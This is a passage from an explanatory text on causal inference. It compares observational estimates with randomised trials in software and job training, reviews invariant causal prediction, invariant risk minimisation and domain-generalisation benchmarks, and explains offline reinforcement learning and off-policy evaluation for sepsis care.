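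Some trials were hard to copy because patients started treatment in hospital, where insurance claims give little detail about drugs. In others, patients had to stop their old medicine on entering the trial, which is not how most people start a new one. Separating these trials from the rest supports the idea that much of the disagreement came from differences in the question being studied, but the researchers made this split after they had the results. The correlation would also still be perfect if every estimate were too high by the same amount, so it can't rule out a constant error.

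The software study by Young and Dillon has a similar problem. In December 2022, Microsoft switched on the new Windows feature for a random set of devices, while other users could choose to turn it on. The observational sample covered 445,286 devices whose users had that choice. The study used two measures of device performance, one that the feature was meant to change and one that was more general. Microsoft hid what the measures were so that it could release the data.

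On the general measure, devices with the feature scored 1.21 points higher than the rest in the raw data. After trimming and adjustment, the difference was 0.21, the same as in the experiment. Without trimming, it was 0.25. The choice of models mattered more than trimming. A random forest with default settings gave an estimate of −55 because a few devices received enormous weights. The better the models predicted outcomes and treatment on unseen data, the closer the final estimate usually came to the experiment's. An analyst can check those predictions without a trial.

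The match is a little less impressive than it looks, because the experiment's figure of 0.21 is also adjusted, from a raw difference of 0.43. Random assignment should leave very little to adjust for in a sample of 435,170 devices, yet 11.5% of the devices that got the feature were classed as "low engaged", compared with 15.2% of the others. Chance cannot explain a gap that large with about 11,500 devices in the smaller group. Perhaps devices that were seldom switched on were less likely to receive the feature. The benchmark therefore relies on the same kind of adjustment it is supposed to test. In the trimmed sample, the experiment's raw difference was 0.31, which is still within the margin of error of 0.21, so the conclusion probably holds.

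No method reproduced the experimental result for the measure that the feature targeted. The adjusted estimate was a fall of 54 percentage points, while the experiment found a fall of 43. Young and Dillon suspect a missing confounder, and point out that the recorded variables barely predict this measure among devices with the feature.

Another possibility is that the feature has a larger effect on people who choose it, perhaps because they use it more. The experiment left out devices whose users had already turned the feature on, so it did not directly measure the effect on those users. In both samples, nearly 99% of the devices without the feature had the targeted outcome. The figure was about 45% for devices whose users had chosen it. If the true effect on those devices was a fall of 43 points, only about 88% of them would have had the outcome without the feature, and they would have had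 to be unusual in a way that the records completely missed. A larger effect may be the simpler explanation. The estimate of 54 points would still be wrong as a forecast for all users, but it could be about right for those who opted in.

Sensitivity analysis made the inaccurate estimate, the one for the targeted measure, look much safer than the estimate for the general measure. A hidden confounder that explained 1.3% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could have reduced the general measure's estimate to zero. For the targeted measure, it would have had to explain about 75%. The analysis was misleading because it tests whether an effect could vanish, which is very unlikely for a fall of 54 points, even though an estimate of that size can easily be wrong by 11 points.

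The observational estimates ranked groups of devices correctly on the targeted measure. The group with the largest fall in the experiment (46 points) also had the largest estimated fall in the observational sample (56 points), and the group with the smallest fall (23 points) also had the smallest estimate (41 points). These estimates would be enough for a company that only wanted to know where the effect was largest.

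### From testing for bias to measuring it

LaLonde asked whether adjusted estimates were right, but a decision-maker may find it more useful to know how wrong they usually are. With many trials of similar treatments, researchers can estimate the distribution of the bias and use it to judge an estimate that no trial has tested.

In *How Much Should We Trust Observational Estimates?* (2025), Bernard, Bryan and colleagues compared adjusted estimates with randomised results from trials in developing countries. According to Chetty and colleagues' summary, the biases were large compared with the differences between the treatments' effects, even with double machine learning. Most of the datasets were small, as is usual for such trials.

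Chetty and colleagues reached a much more favourable result with tax records. They took 37 trials of US job-training and employment programmes from 2000 to 2019, with a total of 21,092 participants. For each trial, they used double machine learning to predict what the participants would have earned without the programme, based on people who had never taken part. They trained and tuned their models without the trials' control groups. The outcome was average yearly earnings two to five years after enrolment, in 2025 dollars.

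The trial estimates and the adjusted estimates had a correlation of 0.93. For Year Up United, which combines classes with an internship, the trial's estimate was $9,627 and the adjusted estimate was $10,116. For Per Scholas, a computing course in New York, the figures were $8,747 and $8,497. For a Los Angeles scheme that gave subsidised jobs to people on welfare, they were $2,004 and $1,913.

Even so, a formal test firmly rejected the idea that the adjusted estimates were unbiased in all 37 trials. By LaLonde's standard, the method failed. Chetty and colleagues went on to estimate the size of the bias. The typical gap between an adjusted estimate and a trial's estimate was $2,333 (the square root of the average squared gap). Some of that was chance variation in the trials' control groups, which was typically $1,366, and some was chance variation in the predictions, typically $795. Independent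 errors add up in squares, so

bias² = 2,333² − 1,366² − 795²,

which gives a typical bias of $1,717.

An adjusted estimate also contains chance error. Including that, the typical total error was $2,073, compared with $2,126 for the trials, which have no bias but fewer participants. The $53 difference is too small to be meaningful, since the two figures have standard errors of $462 and $396. The $2,073 figure also assumes that an observational study would include more trainees than the trials did. With the same numbers of trainees, it would be $2,257.

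The two methods are about equally accurate at these trials' sample sizes. A trial with four times as many people would have half the error, about $1,060. More data would improve the adjusted estimates much less, because the $1,717 of bias would remain.

### What reduced the bias

To find out why they did so much better than LaLonde, Chetty and colleagues applied the older methods to the same 37 trials. The table gives the typical bias of each version.

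| Recorded variables | Linear regression, survey-sized sample | Linear regression, national sample | Double machine learning, survey-sized sample | Double machine learning, national sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like LaLonde's | $4,485 | $3,746 | $3,397 | $3,279 |
| The same, plus a second year of earnings, like Dehejia and Wahba's | $3,960 | $3,753 | $2,971 | $2,907 |
| Full set | $3,365 | $2,698 | $2,769 | $1,717 |

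No single change was enough. A flexible model on LaLonde's variables still had nearly twice the bias of the final version, and so did a linear regression on the full set of variables with a survey-sized sample. The columns for the national sample also use a better comparison group, because Chetty and colleagues limited it to people of similar ages in the same counties as the trainees. For linear regression on LaLonde's variables, this restriction reduced the bias more than the larger sample did.

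Work history was the most important variable to adjust for. Adjusting for it alone left a typical bias of $3,822, compared with $10,603 when adjusting for demographics alone. The propensity score correction made little difference, and without it the bias was $1,900.

Small samples may also explain part of the poor result in developing countries. When Chetty and colleagues cut their comparison sample from the full population to about the size of the control groups in those trials, the bias of their flexible model rose from $1,649 to $3,407.

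### Using the error on a new programme

To apply these figures to a programme that has never had a trial, Chetty and colleagues have to assume that the bias of its estimate comes from the same distribution as the biases in the 37 trials. If the biases also follow a bell curve, a range of $4,063 either side of an estimate should contain the true effect at least 95% of the time.

That is precise enough to tell strong programmes from weak ones, because true effects varied between the trials with a standard deviation of $5,699. It could not show that a programme with an effect of about $2,000, like the Los Angeles one, had any benefit.

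The method can still be more accurate than an old trial when effects vary from place to place. Suppose the true effect at one Year Up United site is $7,000 (one standard deviation across the sites in the programme's trial) above the programme's average. Applying the trial's average to that site would give an error of about $7,050, whereas the typical error of a separate estimate for the site would be $2,073.

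The assumption is most plausible for programmes that recruit similar people in similar ways. Chetty and colleagues limit their claim to career training programmes that have open enrolment or only basic screening and that serve working-age adults with a job history. They leave open how well the method would work for young people or recent immigrants, who have little work history to adjust for.

Some doubt remains even within that range. When Chetty and colleagues left out the welfare-to-work and subsidised-job trials, the estimated bias in the rest fell to zero. They take this to mean $1,717 is a cautious figure for ordinary training programmes. It also means the bias was uneven across trials, so $1,717 is probably too low for a new welfare-to-work scheme. The 37 trials are also not a random sample of programmes, and nine are sites in a single evaluation of Year Up United.

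The paper discloses that its lead author, Raj Chetty, leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes. This is a reason for other researchers to repeat the analysis. Investment could also weaken the assumption behind the estimates. If funding depends on the estimates, a programme can improve its figures by admitting the most motivated applicants, who look the same in tax records as others with similar work histories. The bias would then grow, and new trials would be needed from time to time to detect this, since trials from before 2020 would not show it.

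### Whether the records hold what drove selection

Chetty et al. and Gordon et al. explain their opposite results in the same way: adjustment works when the records contain the factors that determined who got the treatment. People enter job training largely because of their work history, which tax records include. Facebook users see an advertisement because it won an auction, but the stored data don't show why it won.

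The best evidence for this is in the right-hand column of the last table, where adding richer variables cut the bias from $3,279 to $1,717 with the model and the sample held fixed. In advertising, Gordon and colleagues mention Tunuguntla (2021), who had the details of each bid because he built his own bidding system. His estimate matched a randomised experiment, but he also used a different method, so the match may not be due to the data alone.

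Adjusted estimates can match randomised results even when the records omit a reason for enrolling, provided that reason no longer affects the outcome when it is measured. Many adults sign up for training just after losing a job, and earlier tax records cannot show the job loss. Chetty and colleagues' models therefore overestimated income in the year of enrolment. The setback was usually temporary, though, and by the second year the predictions were close to the earnings of the trials' control groups.

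Another explanation is that training has large effects and advertising has small ones. A true lift of 5% looks like 24% if the predicted rate of purchases without the advertisement is about 15% too low. The typical bias of $1,717 in the training study is about 12% of what Per Scholas trainees earned in the year before they enrolled ($13,806). This comparison is rough, because the bias is an average over 37 trials and the earnings come from only one of them. But it suggests that the two sets of predictions may have been wrong by similar proportions, and that the training estimates looked better mainly because an error of that size is small compared with an effect of $8,000 or $9,000.

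Demirel and colleagues propose a way to look for the source of a bias when a trial and matching records are both available. Where a hidden confounder matters most, the bias should be larger and treatment should be harder to predict from the records. An analyst can therefore measure the bias in different groups of people and check whether it is larger where treatment is harder to predict. If the bias is instead largest where it is hardest to predict who ends up in the data, recruitment is the more likely cause. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no hidden variable, although the method also worked in simulations with a continuous one.

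For advertising, a direct comparison could show whether missing data explains the error in adjusted estimates. Facebook would record every auction for a set of campaigns that were also running randomised experiments. Analysts would then estimate each campaign's lift with and without the auction records, using the same users and the same model. If adding the records lowered the typical estimate for purchases from 24% to about 5%, missing data would be the explanation. If the estimate stayed near 24%, the cause would be the models or a lack of comparable users. Gordon and colleagues doubt that a platform could justify the cost, because it would have to store hundreds of details about each of billions of auctions a day, and randomised experiments are often cheaper.

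## Do causal or stable features predict better when circumstances change?

Adjustment probably failed for Facebook's advertisements because nobody had recorded what drove the choice of treatment. Some researchers try to work around such gaps by comparing data from several places. They expect prescribing habits, for example, to vary between hospitals while the way a disease kills people stays the same. A model restricted to features that have the same link to the outcome everywhere should therefore exclude prescribing habits. Supporters expect causes to act through stable mechanisms, so they accept a model that is less accurate where it was trained if it keeps working elsewhere.

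Other researchers expect the model that predicts best in its training setting to also predict best elsewhere. They would use every feature that improves the predictions, causal or not, and focus on better data and training.

### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016, Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen turned the idea of stable features into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction. For every possible set of features, the analyst tests whether people with the same values of those features have the same risk in every environment (hospital, country or period) in the data. The procedure returns the features that belong to every set that passes.

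The two example hospitals, which differ only in their doctors' prescribing habits, show how this works.

| Features used | Risk of death, first hospital | Risk of death, second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| Treatment | Treated 24.8%, untreated 12.8% | Treated 9.2%, untreated 33.2% |
| Severity | Severe 32%, mild 5.6% | Severe 38%, mild 4.4% |
| Severity and treatment | Severe 30% or 40%, mild 4% or 6% | The same |

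Only the bottom row passes, so the procedure returns severity and treatment, the two causes of death in the example. If the records also showed whether a chaplain had visited, this would predict death very well, but any set of features that included it would fail if the two hospitals called chaplains at different stages.

With tests at the usual 5% level, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of returning only direct causes, provided the records contain all the direct causes and these produce the outcome in the same way in every environment. But it may return nothing. If both hospitals had the same prescribing habits, every row would pass, including the one with no features, so no feature would belong to all the passing sets. If severe patients at one hospital were also older and more likely to die, no row would pass.

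Testing every set of variables is also slow, because the 46 variables in the pneumonia study form about 70 trillion sets. With X-rays, it makes little sense to ask whether a single pixel is a cause.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a version for neural networks in 2019. Invariant risk minimisation splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into a few useful quantities, and a classifier w, which turns those quantities into a prediction. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pooled data. Invariant risk minimisation instead looks for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment:

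minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on Φ in each environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. This is hard to solve, because each constraint contains another minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore fixed w at 1 and added a penalty:

minimise Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²].

If the slope is not zero, making the predictions more or less confident would lower the loss in that environment, so the classifier is not the best one there. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

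They tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that recognised every digit correctly would score only 75%. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 90% of the pictures in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

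| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A model that uses only colour learns to predict with 85% confidence, which is too low for the first training environment and too high for the second. The slopes are about −0.087 and +0.087, so its penalty, the sum of their squares, is 0.015. A model that uses only shape is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both environments, so its penalty is zero. Before the penalty is added, the colour model's total loss is about 0.28 lower than the shape model's, so λ must be above about 19 for the shape model to have the lower penalised loss.

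The bottom row of the table shows that deleting colour can work better than the method if someone already knows that colour is the shortcut. The method is for shortcuts that nobody has identified.

The advantage of invariant risk minimisation over ordinary training can be much smaller in easier tests. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a version of the coloured digits test in which ordinary training does fairly well. With 500 training pictures, invariant risk minimisation scored 72% on the shifted test data and ordinary training scored 69%. With 2,000 pictures, the scores were 91% and 90%.

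### Too few environments

Suppose two shortcut features, A and B, both help to identify sick patients. At one training hospital, sick patients average 3 on A and 1 on B, and at another they average 1 on A and 3 on B. Healthy patients average the negatives of these numbers. Neither feature is stable, but their sum looks stable because it averages 4 among the sick at both hospitals. At a third hospital, where sick patients average negative values on both features and healthy patients average positive ones, a model that relied on the sum would fail badly.

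Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for linear models, invariant risk minimisation can settle on such a combination unless the training data have more environments than shortcut features. An X-ray contains far more possible shortcuts than any study has hospitals to use as environments. The problem is worse for non-linear models, because a flexible network can use stable features on inputs that resemble the training data and shortcuts on everything else. Its penalty is almost zero, but it behaves like an ordinarily trained model in the unfamiliar environments the method was designed for.

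One natural response is to collect data from more varied environments, but the kind of variety matters more than the number of environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) describes coloured-digit experiments in which the standard methods failed when the correlation between colour and label reversed. Adding a training environment with a weaker correlation in the usual direction left a large gap between performance in the typical and worst environments. The gap was much smaller when the added environment had the reverse correlation. But getting data in which the shortcut reverses is a large part of the problem.

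Another approach is to train the model to discard any information it does not need, in the hope of removing shortcuts. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, argue that this can remove stable features instead, because shortcuts such as backgrounds and textures are often simpler than stable features such as shapes. They trained a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested it on sketches. Accuracy was 82.6% with a weak penalty on extra information and 44.1% with a penalty 100 times as strong.

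Adding environments can even reduce accuracy. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed amount of training data among more and more environments and trained with CORAL, a method that makes a network's features statistically similar across environments. Accuracy rose to 72.0% and then fell to 69.4%. When the CORAL penalty was 500 times as strong, accuracy fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. They conclude that CORAL discards features that are useful in some environments but not all. CORAL enforces a different kind of stability from invariant risk minimisation, so this result doesn't refute Rosenfeld's point that invariant risk minimisation needs many environments.

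### What should stay the same

Victor Veitch and colleagues defined a more exact goal in 2021, called counterfactual invariance. A model f is counterfactually invariant to an attribute z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if the attribute had been z. For an X-ray model, z could be the hospital. The prediction for a patient should then be the same as it would have been if the other hospital had taken the film.

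A developer can't check invariance directly, because nobody has the same patient's X-ray from both hospitals, just as nobody sees both of a patient's potential outcomes. The developer has to test for consequences of the definition, which depend on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Pneumonia causes the shadows on an X-ray, so an invariant model's predictions should have the same distribution at both hospitals among patients with pneumonia, and also among patients without it. If the input causes the label instead, and a hidden common cause links the label to the attribute, the predictions should have the same distribution for every value of the attribute, without grouping cases by label.

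Choosing the wrong stability condition can make a model's predictions less accurate. For example, about 34% of the X-rays at Mount Sinai had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% at the NIH. A model with the same overall distribution of predictions at both sites could not correctly estimate how common pneumonia is at each.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, set out three conditions that a developer might impose, each suited to a different causal structure:

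- among cases with the same label, the representation is unrelated to the environment
- among cases with the same representation, the label is unrelated to the environment (the aim of invariant risk minimisation)
- the representation is unrelated to the environment overall.

A patient's file can mix all three structures, since some entries are symptoms of the disease, some share a genetic cause with it, and some also reflect unrecorded severity. Behnam and Wang's method tries all the conditions and gives the most weight to the one that a predictive model can come closest to satisfying. They report that it performs better on coloured digits than methods that use only one condition. But its guarantees require environments that differ in several specific ways, so the shortage of suitable environments is still a problem.

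### Reweighting and worst-group training

If someone has recorded the suspected shortcut, a simpler remedy is to divide the training data into groups by shortcut and label and give each group the same total weight. In the example of 1,000 chest films, where most patients with a collapsed lung had drains, each of the four groups (with or without a drain, with or without a collapsed lung) would count as 250 films.

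| Group | Films | Weight of each film | Accuracy of a drain detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 60 | 4.2 | 100% |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 40 | 6.3 | 0% |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 18 | 13.9 | 0% |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 882 | 0.28 | 100% |

After weighting, half of the films with a drain and half of those without show a collapsed lung. The drain no longer helps predict the label, so a model has to use the appearance of the lungs.

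Worst-group training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the average loss on the group where that loss is highest. The developer keeps raising the weight of the group on which the model is currently doing worst. The usual measure of success is worst-group accuracy. The drain detector labels 94% of all films correctly, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

These methods have trouble with small groups. Here, 18 films carry a quarter of the total weight, and a large network can memorise them. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, the group with a collapsed lung and no drain would be empty and no weights could help, which is the overlap problem again.

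Many recent methods are designed to work without recorded groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, assumes that a trained network handles typical cases with a shared rule and memorises the exceptions. The memorised cases should be more fragile, so Kumar slightly alters each training picture and looks for predictions that flip. Kumar tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. Worst-group accuracy was 57.3% with ordinary training, 80.8% after rebalancing with the detected exceptions, and 85.8% using the true groups.

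### Tests on ordinary benchmarks

Researchers deliberately put the shortcuts in the coloured digits and Waterbirds datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine methods on seven image datasets, each containing several environments, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of the other methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both helped to invent invariant risk minimisation the year before, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

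Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who built the DomainBed test suite, regard a method as incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing its settings. On the coloured digits, for example, a developer who chose λ by accuracy in the training environments would set it to zero, because ordinary training is 17 points better there. Finding the right value requires data where colour's link to the label has reversed, which a developer facing a new environment doesn't have.

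Later comparisons gave similar results. Vuong and colleagues list average accuracies on five DomainBed datasets of 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for invariant risk minimisation, though some of these figures may come from earlier papers. Nearly all of the difference comes from DomainNet, where invariant risk minimisation trailed by 7 points. It was 1.5 points ahead on pictures from wildlife cameras. SWAD, which averages a network's weights over the later part of training and does not look for stable features, reached 66.9%. Adding invariant risk minimisation to SWAD lowered the score to 65.4%.

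Small leads in such tables mean little, because repeating an experiment can change a method's score by several points. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists a published score of 53.0% for ordinary training on the wildlife pictures, but its own repeat of the experiment gave 48.6%. The published scores for invariant risk minimisation (50.5%) and group DRO (52.4%) fall between the two.

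In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported a clearer gain from a network with several specialised parts, each trained for stability across only some of the environments. Its accuracy averaged 66.2% on four datasets, compared with 61.9% for a similar network with ordinary training. But they tested the method's components separately on the dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and there the new architecture alone raised accuracy from 86.2% to 89.1%. Adding selective stability left it at 89.0%. Accuracy reached 90.9% only when they also trained the network to send each picture to a few of its parts and to use all the parts about equally. Requiring stability across all the environments lowered it to 87.1%.

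### The 16 tabular tasks

These image tests compare training methods, which may fail to find the causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the features themselves. They used 16 tasks with named variables and chose the causal features by hand, based on published research and expert advice. The tasks included predicting income, voting, diabetes and death in hospital.

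A feature counted as "causal" if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set added features that only plausibly affect the outcome, or that may both affect it and be affected by it. For diabetes, the causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The broader set included obesity, diet and exercise, which affect diabetes but may also change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease were "anti-causal", meaning diabetes contributes to them.

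| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from decision trees to neural networks, and tuned them only on data from the training environments. They then measured accuracy on new people from those environments and on people from a different one. In the diabetes task, for example, the environments were racial groups.

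In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the best accuracy in both the original and new environments, within the margin of error. Models with the broader causal set came next, and those with the strict set came last. In 7 tasks, accuracy also fell significantly more in the new environment for models with the strict set than for models with all the features. The strict set had the smaller drop only for death in hospital, where its models predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

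Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features were useless in the training environment, and in two of the tasks they predicted extremely badly in the new environment. The most surprising result was that adding them to the causal features improved accuracy there in all five tasks.

Automatic methods did not improve the causal approach's results. Eight tasks had enough environments to apply invariant risk minimisation and related methods, but none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the broader causal set. Invariant causal prediction returned any features in only one of six tasks. Another search method labelled the number of weeks worked as a cause of unemployment, when it is surely a result.

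Nastl and Hardt might have misclassified some features, so they trained another 460,000 models to check. They removed causal features one at a time, added other features one at a time to the broader set, and tried 500 random sets for each task. Almost none of these sets predicted better than using all the features. The exception was a task about whether students would answer a question correctly, where models did better outside the training setting without the variable for the skill being tested, even though it is one of the clearest causes in the study.

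The strict sets were a weak comparison, since in 7 tasks their models mostly predicted the more common outcome. The sets also left out many real causes, whereas the theory assumes that the model has every direct cause. These problems weaken the study as a test of the theory, but its result is still strong practical guidance for someone with an ordinary dataset, who will not have every direct cause either.

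The result is also consistent with the mathematics. A model built on all the direct causes has the smallest possible worst-case error when the other features can change by any amount, but this guarantee doesn't cover moderate changes. In the coloured digits, shape (the stable feature) is right 75% of the time, so colour (the shortcut) remains the better predictor in any new environment where it matches the label more than 75% of the time.

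### Whether benchmarks contain the right changes

Defenders of stable features reply that most benchmarks don't test for reliance on shortcuts. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) show in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a new environment can reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the label reverses there, or at least becomes much weaker.

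If researchers train many models and find that those that are more accurate in the training setting are also more accurate in other settings, that is a sign that the features that help in training still help elsewhere. With the coloured digits, by contrast, models that rely more on colour do better in training and worse in the test. Most of the leading benchmarks show the first pattern, so by this standard they cannot show whether removing shortcuts helps. The paper recommends looking for datasets that span a sudden real change, such as a pandemic.

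Language benchmarks can have the same fault. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) studied question-answering models with known shortcuts. Some of the outside datasets used to test such models were worse at revealing these shortcuts than data similar to the training data, partly because the same shortcuts worked in both.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging results can hide the harm shortcuts do. This answers an objection to the reply, which is that shortcuts may seldom do much harm if they seldom reverse in data from real hospitals, cameras and surveys. The team trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several datasets, then searched the test data from the new environment for a subset on which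 the models that did best in the original environment did worst.

In one case, models learned from four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and were then tested on a fifth collection. Across all 71,433 X-rays in the fifth collection, the models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on the original four. On a subset of 55,000, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the original collections tended to be less accurate on these X-rays. Subsets with a negative correlation made up about half of a collection of online comments, a quarter of the wildlife pictures, and only 6% of a set of drawings and photographs. The wildlife subsets tended to show animals that were partly hidden or filmed in infrared.

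The failures are probably real, although a search for negative correlations might find one in any data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested the subsets on models not used in the search, including models with different designs, and the correlation was still negative. It stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero in the hardest examples.

The cause of these negative correlations is less certain. If the fifth hospital's doctors labelled certain X-rays by a different standard, models that had learned the usual standard well would be marked wrong more often, which would also produce a negative correlation. A category of disorders of the lungs' lining was only slightly more common among the chosen X-rays (68% against 61%), so they are not a distinct medical group. A correlation also shows only that better models do worse, not how much worse.

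Results differed again for large models pretrained on both images and text. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models without further training on these datasets, the correlations on the same subsets were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness, because the subsets came from the errors of models trained on one environment, and the larger models may already have been trained on all of the images.

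These findings are a reason to distrust average scores, including those of Nastl and Hardt, who did not look for subgroups where their models failed. But the findings do not show that causal features would have done better on the subgroups they identified. Testing that would require training models on each kind of feature and comparing them on those subgroups.

### A new place or a new action

All of this evidence concerns predictions in a new place where people behave as usual. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what effect it would have, and a feature's stability is not reliable evidence of that.

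An association can be stable without being causal. In the first example hospital, the death rate was 12 points higher among treated patients, although the drug saves lives. Every hospital with similar patients and the same prescribing habits would have the same 12-point difference, so a model using this association would predict deaths equally well in all of them. Causal effects can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee but did much less in California.

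Their study therefore supports using all the features to predict who has diabetes in another population. High blood pressure helps with that prediction, but lowering it would not cure diabetes. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that the links between the hand-picked causal features and the outcome may be confounded, so those features would not be enough to choose a treatment either. Comparisons with randomised trials, like those of job training and advertising, are much better evidence about the effects of actions.

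Stability across hospitals with different prescribing habits helps a little. At both example hospitals, 40% of severe patients die without the drug and 30% die with it, so the hospitals' prescribing rates can't explain the difference. But if doctors at both hospitals avoid giving the drug to frail patients to the same degree, and nobody records frailty, the bias will be the same at both and stability tests won't detect it.

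Acting on a model's predictions can itself change the circumstances. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may prove useful for predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. If the hypothetical pneumonia hospital used its model to decide who could do without intensive care, asthma would change from a sign of low risk to a sign of high risk. Most benchmarks don't include this kind of reversal.

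## Can treatment rules be learned from past records?

Treatment in intensive care is a series of decisions, each of which depends on how the patient responded to the last. A patient with sepsis may get fluids at eight o'clock, a drug to raise blood pressure at noon and more of both in the evening. Ordinary reinforcement learning improves by trial and error, which would be dangerous for patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead tries to learn a rule for the whole sequence from past records alone.

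### States, actions and rewards

The method divides a patient's stay into steps. Each step has a state (a summary of the patient's condition), an action (the treatment) and a reward (a score for the result). A rule, called a policy, picks an action for each state. Its value is the average total reward that would result if doctors followed it.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. They divided each stay into four-hour steps and, for their main tests, sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups. The actions were the 25 combinations of five doses of fluid and five doses of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was zero until the last step, then +100 for survival or −100 for death.

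To learn a rule, a program estimates Q(s, a), the future reward to expect after giving treatment a in state s and choosing the best treatments from then on. It works backwards from the end of the stay:

Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ × the highest Q in the next state].

Here r is the reward at this step, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. The learned rule selects the treatment with the highest Q in each state.

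### Why confounding builds up

Suppose doctors give fluids at eight and use the blood pressure at noon to decide whether to start a vasopressor. The noon blood pressure is a confounder for the vasopressor decision, because low pressure prompts doctors to give the drug and also raises the risk of death. It is also a mediator for the earlier decision, because fluids work partly by raising blood pressure. An ordinary regression containing both treatments cannot estimate both effects correctly, since adjusting for the noon pressure removes part of the effect of the fluids, and leaving it out confounds the effect of the drug. Q-learning avoids this problem by analyzing the decisions one at a time, using only what doctors knew before each.

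An unrecorded confounder is harder to deal with. Suppose doctors prefer to give a useless drug to patients who look strong, and nobody records how patients look. The drug then seems to cut the death rate by 2 percentage points at each step. The Q-value at noon contains this error, and the program uses it to calculate the Q-value at eight. Over 10 steps the errors could add up to 20 points. Choosing the treatment with the highest Q-value increases the problem, because it favours whichever treatments the errors make look best.

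Missing data can have a similar effect. Gottesman and colleagues noticed that their learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively and many had died anyway, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried.

### Estimating the value of an untried rule

Estimating a new rule's value from records of other people's decisions is called off-policy evaluation. The value is

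Σ (chance of history H under the new rule) × (total reward in H),

where a history is everything that happens to one patient. The records show histories under the clinicians' habits, so an analyst has to reweight them. The chance of a history is a product of two kinds of factor: the chance of each treatment given the state, and the chance of each change in the patient's condition given the state and treatment. If the state contains all the confounders, the second kind is the same whoever chose the treatment. It therefore cancels when the analyst divides the history's chance under the new rule by its chance under the clinicians' habits, leaving

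w(H) = product over all steps of (chance that the rule gives this treatment) / (chance that clinicians give it).

The importance-sampling estimate of the rule's value is then

(1/N) × Σ w(H) × (total reward in H),

summed over the N patients. This is propensity weighting repeated at every step, and it needs unconfoundedness and overlap at every step too.

Most learned rules name one treatment for each state, so a patient whose doctors departed from the rule even once has a weight of zero. If clinicians match the rule with probability one half at each of 10 steps, only about 1 patient in 1,024 matches throughout. Of 10,000 patients, only about 10 then count toward the estimate, each with a weight of 1,024. If 2 of them die, the estimated death rate is 2 × 1,024/10,000, or about 20%. One more death would raise it to 31%. With 20 steps, it would take about a million patients to find one who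 matched.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on the same 10 people.

Gottesman and colleagues found much the same in real data, where an average of only 25 of 3,855 test patients had any weight under the learned rule. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay leaves fewer chances to depart from the rule. Even a rule that always gave the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

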